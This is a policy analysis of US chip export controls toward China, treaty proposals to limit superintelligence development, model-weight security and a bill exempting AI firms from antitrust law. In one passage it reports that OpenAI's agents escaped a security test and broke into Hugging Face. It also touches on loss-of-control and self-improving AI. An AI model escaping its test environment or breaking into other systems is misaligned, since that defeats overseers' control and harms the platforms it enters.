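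The two purposes would also lead to different conditions for lifting the controls. The bill has no provision for relaxing them if China accepts inspections or limits on dangerous training. A hawk has little reason to want one, but a president who hoped to offer China access to tools in exchange for either commitment would have to ask Congress to change the law or wait for it to expire.

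## Chip controls as the basis for an agreement with China

China hawks and AI safety advocates can both support keeping Nvidia's best chips from China while disagreeing about the purpose. Hawks want to win the AI race. Some safety advocates hope the controls will eventually make it possible to slow the race, because a government that controls the supply of chips can offer chips to countries that accept limits and inspections. Such an agreement would also require American companies to accept limits, and Washington to relax the controls if China complied.

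Researchers have proposed at least three kinds of arrangement. Hendrycks and colleagues want the great powers to deter each other from rushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, while keeping chips from terrorists. Belfield would let countries import the best chips only if they met the standards of an international agency. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) offer a draft treaty that would halt the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. MIRI thinks that building it with anything like current methods could kill everyone.

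| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Belfield | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could hold advanced chips | Great powers and licensed buyers | Countries that meet the agency's standards | Treaty members, in declared data centres |
| Who would inspect them | Export officials, and rivals by agreement | An international agency and auditors | American and Chinese inspectors, and a joint technical body |
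| What China would gain | Protection from an American monopoly | A way to regain access to the best chips | Access to chips, and a veto over the rules |
| What would restrain American developers | Fear of sabotage, and compulsory safety tests | Risk assessments and perhaps prior approval | A ban on large training runs |

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues do not think a voluntary moratorium would work. Armed forces want the abilities that are supposed to trigger a pause, such as hacking, and neither side could check whether the other was secretly continuing. They also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission recommended in 2024. Satellites would easily spot the site, and China would not wait quietly while the United States either gained lasting dominance or lost control of its own system.

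The paper would instead rely on the threat of sabotage by rivals, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Spies might corrupt the training data, or hackers might make the chips fail. The paper argues that this threat already exists and that governments mainly need to keep it stable, for example by building data centres far from cities and agreeing not to bury them.

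The threat also gives each side a reason to accept inspections. A nervous government might attack a data centre that only runs a chatbot, so the owner benefits from showing rivals what the chips are doing. The paper suggests, though it calls the idea speculative, that an AI system could examine the code on site and report only whether the data centre was building a dangerous new model, which would protect commercial and military secrets.

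China would keep its chips under this plan. The United States would track its own chips and urge China to do the same, much as it helped Russia secure uranium and chemical weapons after the Soviet Union collapsed. The existing American export controls would apparently stay, since the paper's example of smuggling is a buyer in Singapore who imports chips under licence and then diverts them to China. China would get some protection from an American monopoly, but no more chips than it has now. Hawks would find this the easiest of the three plans to accept, although those who want the largest possible lead would have to give up hope of a decisive one.

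Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that the threat of sabotage is so reliable. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over a project that looks harmless. They think a government would be much more likely to take that risk if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. The threat might therefore be too weak to stop a project early on and become believable only when war was a real danger. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so two governments could honestly disagree about who was ahead.

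### Chips in return for safeguards

Belfield models a "Secure Chips Agreement" on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to countries that don't meet the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. The agreement would apply the same rule to large quantities of the most advanced AI chips.

The system would grow in stages. Each chip would get a unique number, and companies would report every sale to a shared registry. Reports from only six companies would be enough to start it: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Auditors would make random checks, and if a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Later chips might include hardware that limited how many could work together. Countries that the members did not fully trust could then buy chips that were useful for running models but not for training the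 largest ones. Members would refuse chips to countries outside the agency's system only in the last stage.

The same safeguards would apply in the United States. Developers would have to assess the risks of their largest training runs in advance and might eventually need a regulator's approval. A company that refused would be barred from building up a large stock of chips. Belfield thinks members would keep their bargaining power because chips go out of date within a few years. In his view, a country that broke the rules would therefore soon fall behind, even if it kept its existing chips.

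China would probably start outside the agency. Belfield gives three reasons: general hostility between the two countries, Chinese anger about the existing controls, and American fears of espionage. Belfield answers the objection that this would antagonise Beijing further by arguing that the existing controls cut China off completely, while the agreement would at least offer a way back in. That was a better answer in 2024, when the paper came out. In 2026 BIS approved hundreds of thousands of H200s for companies with Chinese ties without asking China to regulate its AI developers or admit inspectors to check their training runs. Beijing has less reason to accept safeguards in exchange for chips if it can get good chips anyway.

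In the same paper, Belfield also proposes a joint project in which the United States, its allies and leading companies would carry out the largest training runs. China could not join, though the project could send Beijing edited versions of its risk assessments and test results as reassurance. The project might also get each new generation of chips first. That would make the offer even less attractive to China, which would be accepting inspections in return for chips that were always one generation behind.

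The nuclear precedent also suggests that inspections could be slow to arrange. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957 but did not adopt its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. American companies may be as reluctant as foreign governments to accept inspections. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty that bans biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets.

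### A treaty that binds American chips

MIRI's draft would restrict American companies far more than any chip bill before Congress. Within 120 days, each member would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a data centre declared to the other members. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect universities and start-ups as well as Microsoft. Private owners could keep their chips but would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval before moving any. Inspectors could install cameras and measure electricity use. They could also require slow connections between chips, so that the chips could run finished models but not train large ones. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

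The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both on site. These limits are low compared with the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations DeepSeek used to train V3, or the 10^26 at which the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights began. Companies could keep running their existing models, but they could not use current methods to train a new one that matched them.

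Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit by working out what someone could do with undeclared chips. At a realistic rate, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. At the same efficiency, 10,000 hidden H100s could reach the banned level of 10^24 in little more than a day, so the treaty would have to account for chips already sold, including those smuggled to China.

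The United States and China would run the system through a council that could act only if both agreed. Either could also veto decisions by the technical body below it. Members could buy AI chips from each other with a presumption of approval, so the American chip embargo on China would largely end. Each sale of chipmaking machines would need the council's consent, because a country could import them, leave the treaty and keep producing chips for years. The United States could therefore keep blocking China from buying the best Dutch lithography machines. An American president could sign this treaty and keep the policy behind the MATCH Act, but not the AI Overwatch Act's bar on selling Blackwell chips.

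Countries outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial for chips and machines. The council could also cap the world's production of AI chips, which would cost Nvidia much more than losing its Chinese customers. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. The draft suggests Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

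Chip controls alone would not be enough, because developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Each year, the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to about a third of what it was. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to drop to five or six after one year and to two after the next. The draft therefore also bans some AI research, and would use interviews and whistleblowers to check on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do it. Scher and colleagues accept that there is no political will for this yet and that the United States would give up its technological lead. For hawks, losing that lead is a decisive objection, because they support chip controls in order to keep it.

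### Do the controls provoke a race?

Safety advocates disagree about whether chip controls make an agreement with China more likely. Critics fear a spiral in which Beijing decides that Washington wants permanent dominance and spends heavily on its own chips and models, American officials take this spending as proof of a race, and developers in both countries cut back on testing to keep up. Rendall and colleagues warn that the United States could lose such a race, that the rivalry could lead to war, or that people could lose control of the AI. Their argument concerns racing in general, but it bears on chip controls because it is hard to deny a country a whole generation of technology without seeming hostile.

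The argument is strongest if China is not already racing. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet seem determined to reach superintelligence first. Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, mentions general AI but says only that the country will "explore development paths" for it.

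The controls may partly explain this restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make no sense for Chinese laboratories to bet everything on scaling when they have fewer advanced chips and less money than their American rivals. If that is right, selling China more chips could start the race that critics want to prevent. Ng also thinks that spreading AI through the economy suits China's strengths in manufacturing. If so, China might keep this strategy even if it had plenty of chips. The available evidence can't show which explanation is right, and each side of the dispute relies on a different one.

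There is also little direct evidence that the controls have hardened attitudes in Beijing. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in the summer of 2025 when the Trump administration published its AI plan. The plan opens by describing a "race to achieve global dominance", and a Chinese participant said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, and it was about American rhetoric. If the rhetoric made guardrails harder to argue for, Washington could change it and keep the controls.

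Critics also point out that a registry run by Nvidia and TSMC would not include chips from Chinese factories. Chinese production is still small, but if it grew, both the registry and the offer of American chips would be less useful to anyone who wants a treaty.

### Lending support to the race

Some critics worry more about the US government than about China's. Technology companies often argue that regulating AI would help China win. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests on powerful models. According to Transformer, the site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls this kind of reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead.

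Safety advocates who adopt the hawks' language may make this argument more persuasive. A group that warns senators about Chinese hypersonic missiles to win votes for chip tracking could find it harder a year later to persuade the same senators that American developers should slow down.

It is hard to know how much difference this makes. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018, four years before the chip controls, that restrictions could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Opponents of SB 1047 would presumably have mentioned China whatever safety groups had said about chips. Politicians can also support both chip controls and limits at home, as Elizabeth Warren does. The critics would have a stronger case if they could name legislators who supported chip controls because of safety groups and then opposed safety rules for the same reason.

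### Time, verification and bargaining power

Defenders of the controls say that a longer lead would give American developers more time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Tighter controls might extend that, and Dario Amodei has suggested that they could hold China back by a few years. Abiri doubts that such a lead would last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Those figures may overstate how far China had caught up, because models of different ability can score almost the same on an easy test. Even a lead of several years would help only if American developers used the time for safety work.

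Defenders also say that a country with fewer chips is easier to inspect, but this is true only if inspectors know where the chips are, and a ban drives part of the trade into smuggling. Estimates of smuggling into China are so uncertain that a treaty could hardly begin by accounting for every group of more than 16 chips. Licensed sales leave a record of the buyer, so someone who cared mainly about verification could reasonably prefer licensed sales with location checks to a stricter ban that leaked. Hawks, and safety advocates who mainly want a longer lead, would still prefer the ban.

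The third defence of the controls is that they give Beijing a reason to negotiate. For this to work, China has to want the chips and believe that Washington would sell them on terms China could accept. The evidence that China wants them is mixed, since Chinese executives complain of shortages but officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. Washington's reversal on the H20 during the 2025 trade talks suggests that it will bargain over chips, though in that case it wanted magnets in return.

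An agreement with China depends as much on its terms as on the willingness to talk. According to Transformer's summary, the "entente" that Amodei described in 2024 would have authoritarian countries become liberal democracies in exchange for AI's economic benefits, or face a stronger AI-equipped military. China's leaders might conceivably let inspectors into data centres, but they have no reason to accept terms that would end their own rule.

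### Hawks and the talks of 2026

Most hawks do not want to bargain with the controls. The AI Overwatch Act would temporarily stop the president from offering Blackwell chips to China. For now this suits safety advocates who want an agreement, because a president who trades chips for soybeans or magnets has less to offer in exchange for inspections. The two groups would oppose each other if a president proposed to trade chips for inspections.

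Hawks would have good arguments in that dispute. China could break its promise the day after the chips arrived, and the United States could not get them back. Belfield would answer that China would soon need newer ones. But chips stay useful for a few years, and many safety advocates think superintelligence could arrive within that time. The sooner they expect it, the less they can rely on Belfield's answer. Scher and colleagues would require a country that left the treaty to hand over or disable its large clusters under supervision. But they acknowledge that North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

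Even talking to China about AI was controversial in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation on regulation. Conservatives accused him of "schmoozing with top Chinese AI governance officials", Transformer reports. The head of the American Edge Project, a campaign group funded by Meta, said Sanders was walking into a Chinese propaganda effort against American data centres. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

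By September Bessent was more open to talks. Caputo and Curi reported that the United States was willing to discuss "shared risks" with China. Trump and Xi met at the White House that month and agreed on a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Before the two presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Bessent announced a dialogue on "superintelligence", the administration's word for AI in general. The two sides would share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for the alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

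Officials had not explained publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. An obvious test of the channel would be an incident like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a security test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A government that reported such an incident to its main rival would be admitting that one of its leading companies had lost control of a system, and revealing some of what that system could do.

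MIRI's plan for reaching its treaty in stages also begins with joint declarations and a secure line between officials. Next, each country would tell the other about large training runs before they began. Chip inspections and limits on training would come later. Bessent's announcement covers part of the early work but none of the limits. The talks also didn't seem to soften the controls. On 19 November, the last day of the Shenzhen summit, BIS published its rule on rented chips, which Bessent's department had helped to write.

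## The alliance for securing model weights

A Chinese company that cannot buy enough chips to train a leading AI model might steal one from an American company. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece apparently from 2025, warned that Chinese developers could use stolen models to get around the chip controls and profit from billions of dollars of American investment. China hawks therefore tend to see securing model weights as part of the same policy as the chip controls. AI safety advocates fear that a thief would remove a model's safeguards, use it recklessly or lose control of it. They would worry about a thief from any country, but the same security measures protect against all of them.

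Congress has considered two main bills on the subject. Neither would require an AI company to improve its security.

### What a thief would have to do

Helen Toner sat on OpenAI's board until 2023 and runs CSET, the Georgetown centre where several designers of the 2022 chip controls had worked. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) said that the weights of a leading model probably fill a file of several terabytes. Someone who copies the file gets the model's abilities without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it.

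Sending the three-terabyte file (24 trillion bits) would take nearly seven hours over a connection that carries a billion bits a second. If the company limits outgoing traffic to ten million bits a second, the theft would take about four weeks, giving security staff much longer to notice it. Companies can also keep the weights on dedicated machines, let fewer people and programs read them, and check the background of anyone given access.

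How much security a company needs depends on who is trying to get in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND Corporation study by Nevo and colleagues, describes five security levels. A company at level one can stop an amateur, and a company at level two can stop a professional hacker looking for an easy target. Level three should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Level four is meant to withstand routine operations by the most capable states, and level five is meant to withstand an operation that such a state treats as a top priority. According to the study, developers could make many improvements immediately, but resisting the strongest attackers would take large investments over a longer period.

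MacKenzie's *New Bill Would Create “AI Security Playbook”* says that in mid-2025 independent experts still thought the United States was years from being able to protect weights against a well-resourced state. In April 2026 Toner told senators that American developers remained vulnerable to hackers and insiders, and she listed several thefts. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing confidential files, many of them about Google's AI chips. Three months later hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading laboratories. None of these thieves is known to have taken the weights of a leading model.

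Distillation is a separate problem, because the copier uses the model as a customer would and never touches the weights. Even a perfectly guarded data centre would not prevent it. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed. Toner stressed that distillation cannot copy a whole model. It mostly produces training data, and she said the public evidence does not show how much it has helped Chinese developers. Campaigners for weight security often treat distillation and the theft of weights as one threat, but a company has to watch its customers to guard against distillation, and its staff and networks to guard against theft.

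### The NSA's security playbook

The Advanced AI Security Readiness Act deals mainly with theft. It would direct the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, to write a "playbook" for defending advanced AI. Representative Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, introduced it in June 2025 with Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, who led the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Fox News' *Rep. LaHood says new AI bill directs NSA to create 'security playbook'* presented the bill as part of the technology race with China.

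The text also draws heavily on AI safety, however. According to the copy of the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, the playbook would cover AI that matches human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking, persuading people, acting autonomously and improving itself. The NSA would have to study companies' "preparedness frameworks" and "scaling policies", the names OpenAI and Anthropic use for their plans to manage catastrophic risks. It would also have to work with a federally funded research centre that had studied how to protect models from states. RAND, which runs several federally funded centres, fits that description well.

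Brad Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, endorsed the bill. Carson called it a first step towards "hardening lab security". As in the letters on chips he signed in 2025, he did not mention AI catastrophe.

The most ambitious part of the bill would require the NSA to assess what level of security would need heavy government involvement in developing AI. The NSA would have to describe a hypothetical project to build the most advanced systems in a secure government facility, with security clearances for the staff. Hendrycks and colleagues argued against such a project because rivals would try to sabotage it. A hawk might welcome the plan as preparation for winning the race, while a safety advocate might think it would improve control over a dangerous system or give China a reason to speed up. The bill avoids this dispute by requiring only an analysis. It also states that the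 question about government involvement does not authorise any regulation.

That November, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a similar bill, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025). It would require the NSA to consult BIS and other agencies, according to ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems*. Kelly backed the bill because the economy increasingly depends on AI. "If it's vulnerable, we're vulnerable," he said in his office's *Kelly, Young Introduce Legislation to Protect American AI Innovation*.

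Congress has not passed either bill, but on 18 December 2025 it enacted a smaller version of the idea as part of the annual defence act (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601*, 2025). The NSA must now write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states, and may work with companies that volunteer. The law sets no deadline, omits the reports to Congress that both bills would have required, and leaves out the government project. It also doesn't cover the "other highly resourced actors" that the House bill included alongside states. This matters more to people who fear criminals or terrorists with a stolen model than to people who mainly fear China.

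### Sharing threats without breaking antitrust law

Banks and Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, introduced the other bill, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, on 23 July 2026. It would protect AI companies from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, when they work together on certain dangers.

If Anthropic finds accounts that seem to be distilling its model, it can send the details to OpenAI and Google so they can look for the same customers. American developers already share some of this information under a 2015 cybersecurity law, but Toner had heard in private conversations that company lawyers advise them to limit it. In a Just Security article, Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute and his co-authors argue that this legal uncertainty makes distillation easier and so speeds the spread of advanced AI to adversaries.

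The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) defines the dangers broadly enough to cover the concerns of both hawks and safety advocates. The definition includes the theft or distillation of AI by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, help with biological and other weapons, and serious damage to critical infrastructure. It also includes AI that people can no longer control or switch off, and AI that improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these outcomes.

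A company would have to act for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing such a risk, and prove it if sued. Companies that receive information would need internal controls to stop their staff from using it for anything else. The clause on sharing information would not excuse price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts.

### Sixteen reasons for one bill

*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies Combat* (2026), published by Senator Jim Banks's office, includes statements from sixteen supporters. The table shows which dangers each supporter mentioned, with self-improving AI listed under loss of control and threats to hospitals and other infrastructure under misuse.

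| Supporter | Type of organisation | Foreign rivals or theft | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software & Information Industry Association | Trade group | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alliance for Secure AI | Advocacy group on AI risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encode AI | AI safety campaign group | Yes | | Yes |
| AI Policy Network | Lobbying group on advanced AI | Yes | | Yes |
| Association for Competitive Technology | Trade group | Yes | Yes | |
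| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | AI safety lobbying group | Yes | | |
| Heritage Foundation | Conservative think tank | Yes | | |
| American Enterprise Institute | Conservative think tank | Yes | | |
| American Compass | Conservative think tank | Yes | | |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Technology think tank | Yes | | |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Advocacy group | Yes | | |
| Law Reform Institute | Legal policy group | Yes | | |
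| Health-ISAC | Health sector's threat-sharing network | | Yes | |
| America First Policy Institute | Pro-Trump think tank | | | |
| SeedAI | AI policy group | | | |
| Google | AI developer | | | |

Twelve supporters mentioned foreign rivals or theft, while only four mentioned misuse and four mentioned loss of control. The last three in the table spoke more generally about security, legal clarity and American leadership.

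Heritage, Encode and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supported the same text, but their statements only partly reflected their usual concerns. Heritage, as expected, wrote about Chinese espionage. Encode mentioned both "a foreign adversary stealing a frontier model" and "a serious loss of control". The Action Fund wrote about theft by "bad actors and global competitors" and the harm that compromised systems could do. It did not mention pathogens or loss of control, although its parent organisation is best known for warning that AI could cause human extinction. A software trade association gave a fuller list of catastrophic risks than the Action Fund did.

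Among the conservatives, only Heritage and the American Enterprise Institute referred to China by name. The America First Policy Institute did not mention any foreign country, even though Banks's office had presented the bill as a response to Chinese espionage.

These statements are weak evidence of what each group privately cares about most. Supporters wrote them for publication beside a hawkish Republican's name, and the trade association may have repeated the bill's list of dangers. The statements are better evidence that safety groups are comfortable defending security measures as protection against foreign theft. The Action Fund had similarly argued for chip tracking by pointing to Chinese missiles.

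### Permission to slow down

None of the sixteen statements mentioned the bill's most consequential clause, which would let companies go beyond sharing information and agree to delay or limit the release, use, development or training of AI. The companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing beforehand but would not need its approval, and the public would have no right to see the notice.

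The clause could legalize the kind of slowdown that Dario Amodei hoped to arrange with Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Under the bill, Anthropic and Google could agree to postpone a training run for six months if they did so purely to reduce one of the listed risks. Safety advocates who want a longer lead hope the leader will use it in roughly this way.

Schiff and Banks described the clause differently. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, mentioned "delaying or limiting the deployment of high-risk AI models", which was accurate but omitted that the clause also covers training. Banks's release mentioned only coordinating responses to a loss of control. Their lists of supporters also differed. Only Schiff's included the Future of Life Institute, which organised a well-known open letter in 2023 calling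 for a pause in AI development, and only Banks's included Heritage, the American Enterprise Institute and American Compass. The senators may have collected endorsements separately, but each list suited its sponsor's audience.

Hawks have some protection against a pause that they think would help China. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the listed risks overall, and those risks include China developing AI in ways that seriously threaten American security. An administration could therefore argue that a six-month delay in California would give Chinese developers time to catch up. A judge would have to decide whether the delay was more dangerous than training the model on schedule. That question is close to the main disagreement between those who want the largest possible lead and those who want to use it to proceed more cautiously.

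Most of the visible opposition concerns slowdowns rather than defences against theft. By the autumn of 2026 AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. In September Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The next month the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt by established companies to keep out competitors (Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

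Critics on the left were also suspicious. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse, though they proposed another way for companies to hold safety talks. As Yandle's theory would predict, the companies that could agree to slow down also have the most to gain from keeping newcomers behind them.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust specialists whether companies that slowed AI development for safety should have special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed an exemption written by Congress, but many wanted guidance from the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. One noted that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competitors. Another cited a 1978 case in which a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding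 by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence. The contributor who trusted the companies least wanted the government to regulate AI directly instead.

In April, Toner had also recommended guidance rather than a new law, but only for defences against distillation, misuse and other security threats. Such guidance would help companies catch distillers but wouldn't let the companies agree on a pause. Hawks would lose little under that approach, but safety advocates would lose the part of the bill that could slow AI down.

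By contrast, Gail Slater of American Compass, who had run the Justice Department's antitrust division under Trump, thought the exemption was "well crafted" to limit the danger to competition. Her statement, too, was about defending against foreign adversaries rather than agreeing on delays.

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, introduced the House version with eight colleagues from both parties, and it went to the Judiciary Committee in July (U.S. House of Representatives, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). The science-policy news service FYI listed the Senate version that month and recorded no action on it after its introduction (*Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026).

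The sponsors had also tried to pass the exemption through the defence bill. In June, Latta proposed a similar exemption, including for agreed delays, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*. Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill earlier in the year, but that by September it was apparently at risk of being removed. If the final bill omits the exemption and Congress does not pass it separately, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January 2027. The two playbook bills will also have to be reintroduced if Congress does not pass them before then.

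### From distillation to chip exports

In April 2026 the White House warned that China was running deliberate campaigns to copy American models through distillation. Safety-minded groups responded by asking the government to stop AI chip exports to China.

The connection makes technical sense because distilling a model and running stolen weights both require chips. A company that distils a model has to train its own model on the answers it has collected, and more chips let it make better use of those answers. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a thief would need at least 22 of them to run one uncompressed copy of a three-terabyte model. Serving a national economy or an army would take many thousands.

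For hawks, chip controls therefore reduce the damage from a theft, because China could not use a stolen model widely. The controls are less help to a safety advocate who fears that someone will use a single copy to design a pathogen. Three servers with eight chips each would be enough for that, and smugglers have moved far more chips. People with this fear have to care more about preventing the theft.

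The groups also asked for more than some hawks were prepared to support. In July, Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) said the AI Overwatch Act would write into law the controls in the administration's H200 rule, which allows licensed sales. The office even took some credit for that rule, saying the rule had adopted the core principles of the GAIN AI Act. A full stop to exports would have meant abandoning it.

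The administration did not treat its warning as a reason to change policy, and in November the treasury secretary still thought the chip restrictions were sufficient. An official can consistently want to sell hardware to Chinese companies and stop them from copying software, much as David Sacks wanted the world to run on American technology without giving it away. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) had already described chip sales as the main exception to a policy of separating the two countries' technology. Weight security can win support from people who reject tighter chip controls, so its potential alliance is larger than the one for those controls.

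### Who belongs to both alliances

The two alliances share several, but not all, of their most active members. The table compares what the main participants have done in each.

| Participant | On chips | On securing models |
|---|---|---|
| Jim Banks | Wrote the GAIN AI Act and championed the AI Overwatch Act | Introduced the threat-sharing bill with Schiff |
| John Moolenaar | Supported chip tracking and questioned the Gulf deals | Co-sponsored the playbook bill |
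| Raja Krishnamoorthi | Argued for keeping the best chips from China | Co-sponsored the playbook bill |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Published letters against H20 sales and for the GAIN AI Act | Endorsed the playbook bill |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Campaigned for the Chip Security Act | Endorsed the threat-sharing bill |
| American Compass | Oren Cass signed the chip letters | Gail Slater endorsed the threat-sharing bill |
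| American Enterprise Institute | Scissors and Wong called for tighter limits | Will Rinehart endorsed the threat-sharing bill |
| Elizabeth Warren | Pushed for the three chip bills with Banks | Did not sponsor either bill |
| Microsoft | Supported the GAIN AI Act | Not on either senator's list of supporters |
| Anthropic | Supported the GAIN AI Act and attacked H200 sales | Reported distillation, but not on either list |

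Banks is the clearest link between the chip bills and the threat-sharing bill. In July, a news report on his website named him and Warren as leaders of the effort to put the chip bills into the defence bill (Senator Jim Banks's office, 2026). Eight days later, he introduced the threat-sharing bill with a different Democrat. Warren has long wanted tougher antitrust enforcement, so an exemption for large technology companies would be awkward for her to support. Her absence may also mean nothing, since senators sponsor only a fraction of the bills they like.

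Several other senators prominent in the chip dispute, including Pete Ricketts and Tom Cotton, did not sponsor either security bill when it was introduced. The newcomers are more varied. Health-ISAC joined because hospitals suffer from cyberattacks, and two trade associations joined because their members wanted legal protection. Google is the only leading AI developer on either senator's list, although OpenAI and Anthropic would also benefit from the exemption.

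### Who pays

Chip controls cost sellers such as Nvidia and ASML a great deal of money, and these companies have lobbyists and close relations with governments. Strong weight security would instead require the AI laboratories to buy dedicated equipment, hire security staff and accept slower research, because engineers who need permission to use the weights can run fewer experiments.

Laboratories have some reason to pay these costs themselves, since a thief could become a competitor. But a laboratory whose weights are stolen bears only part of the damage. If the thief used the model for a cyberattack, the public would bear the rest. A laboratory that spends a year on security while its rivals do not may also lose customers. Laboratories may therefore choose less protection than either hawks or safety advocates would like.

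So far Congress has not tried to make up the difference. The NSA's guidance costs companies nothing unless they choose to follow it, and the threat-sharing bill would reduce their legal risk. Such measures are much easier to pass, as the defence act of December 2025 shows. Its negotiators kept the NSA guidance but dropped the GAIN AI Act after Nvidia lobbied against it.

Stricter measures would meet more resistance. Toner said that state employment laws may discourage companies from vetting and monitoring their staff closely enough to stop spies. Changing those laws would place part of the burden on employees, especially Chinese and other foreign researchers. She wanted companies to identify individuals who should not have access, without driving away the foreigners American AI depends on. The Diffusion Rule had exempted many foreign employees from its control on model weights, but a hawk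 who sees every Chinese engineer as a possible spy might want to go further than Toner.

To counter distillation, a company could demand identity documents, limit how many questions each account may ask, or hide some of the model's reasoning. Toner warned that such measures would also affect legitimate users and make American products less attractive. She feared that companies might move staff to this work from detecting Chinese cyberattacks, which could be more dangerous than distillation.

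Security can also conflict with openness, which many safety advocates want from AI companies. A company might refuse to publish its safety test results because spies would read them. Toner told senators not to accept this excuse, because companies can disclose their test results, the goals they train their models to pursue, and their use of AI in their own research without revealing much about how to build a model. She wanted Congress to protect employees who report dangers and to let companies share the most sensitive information privately with officials or auditors.

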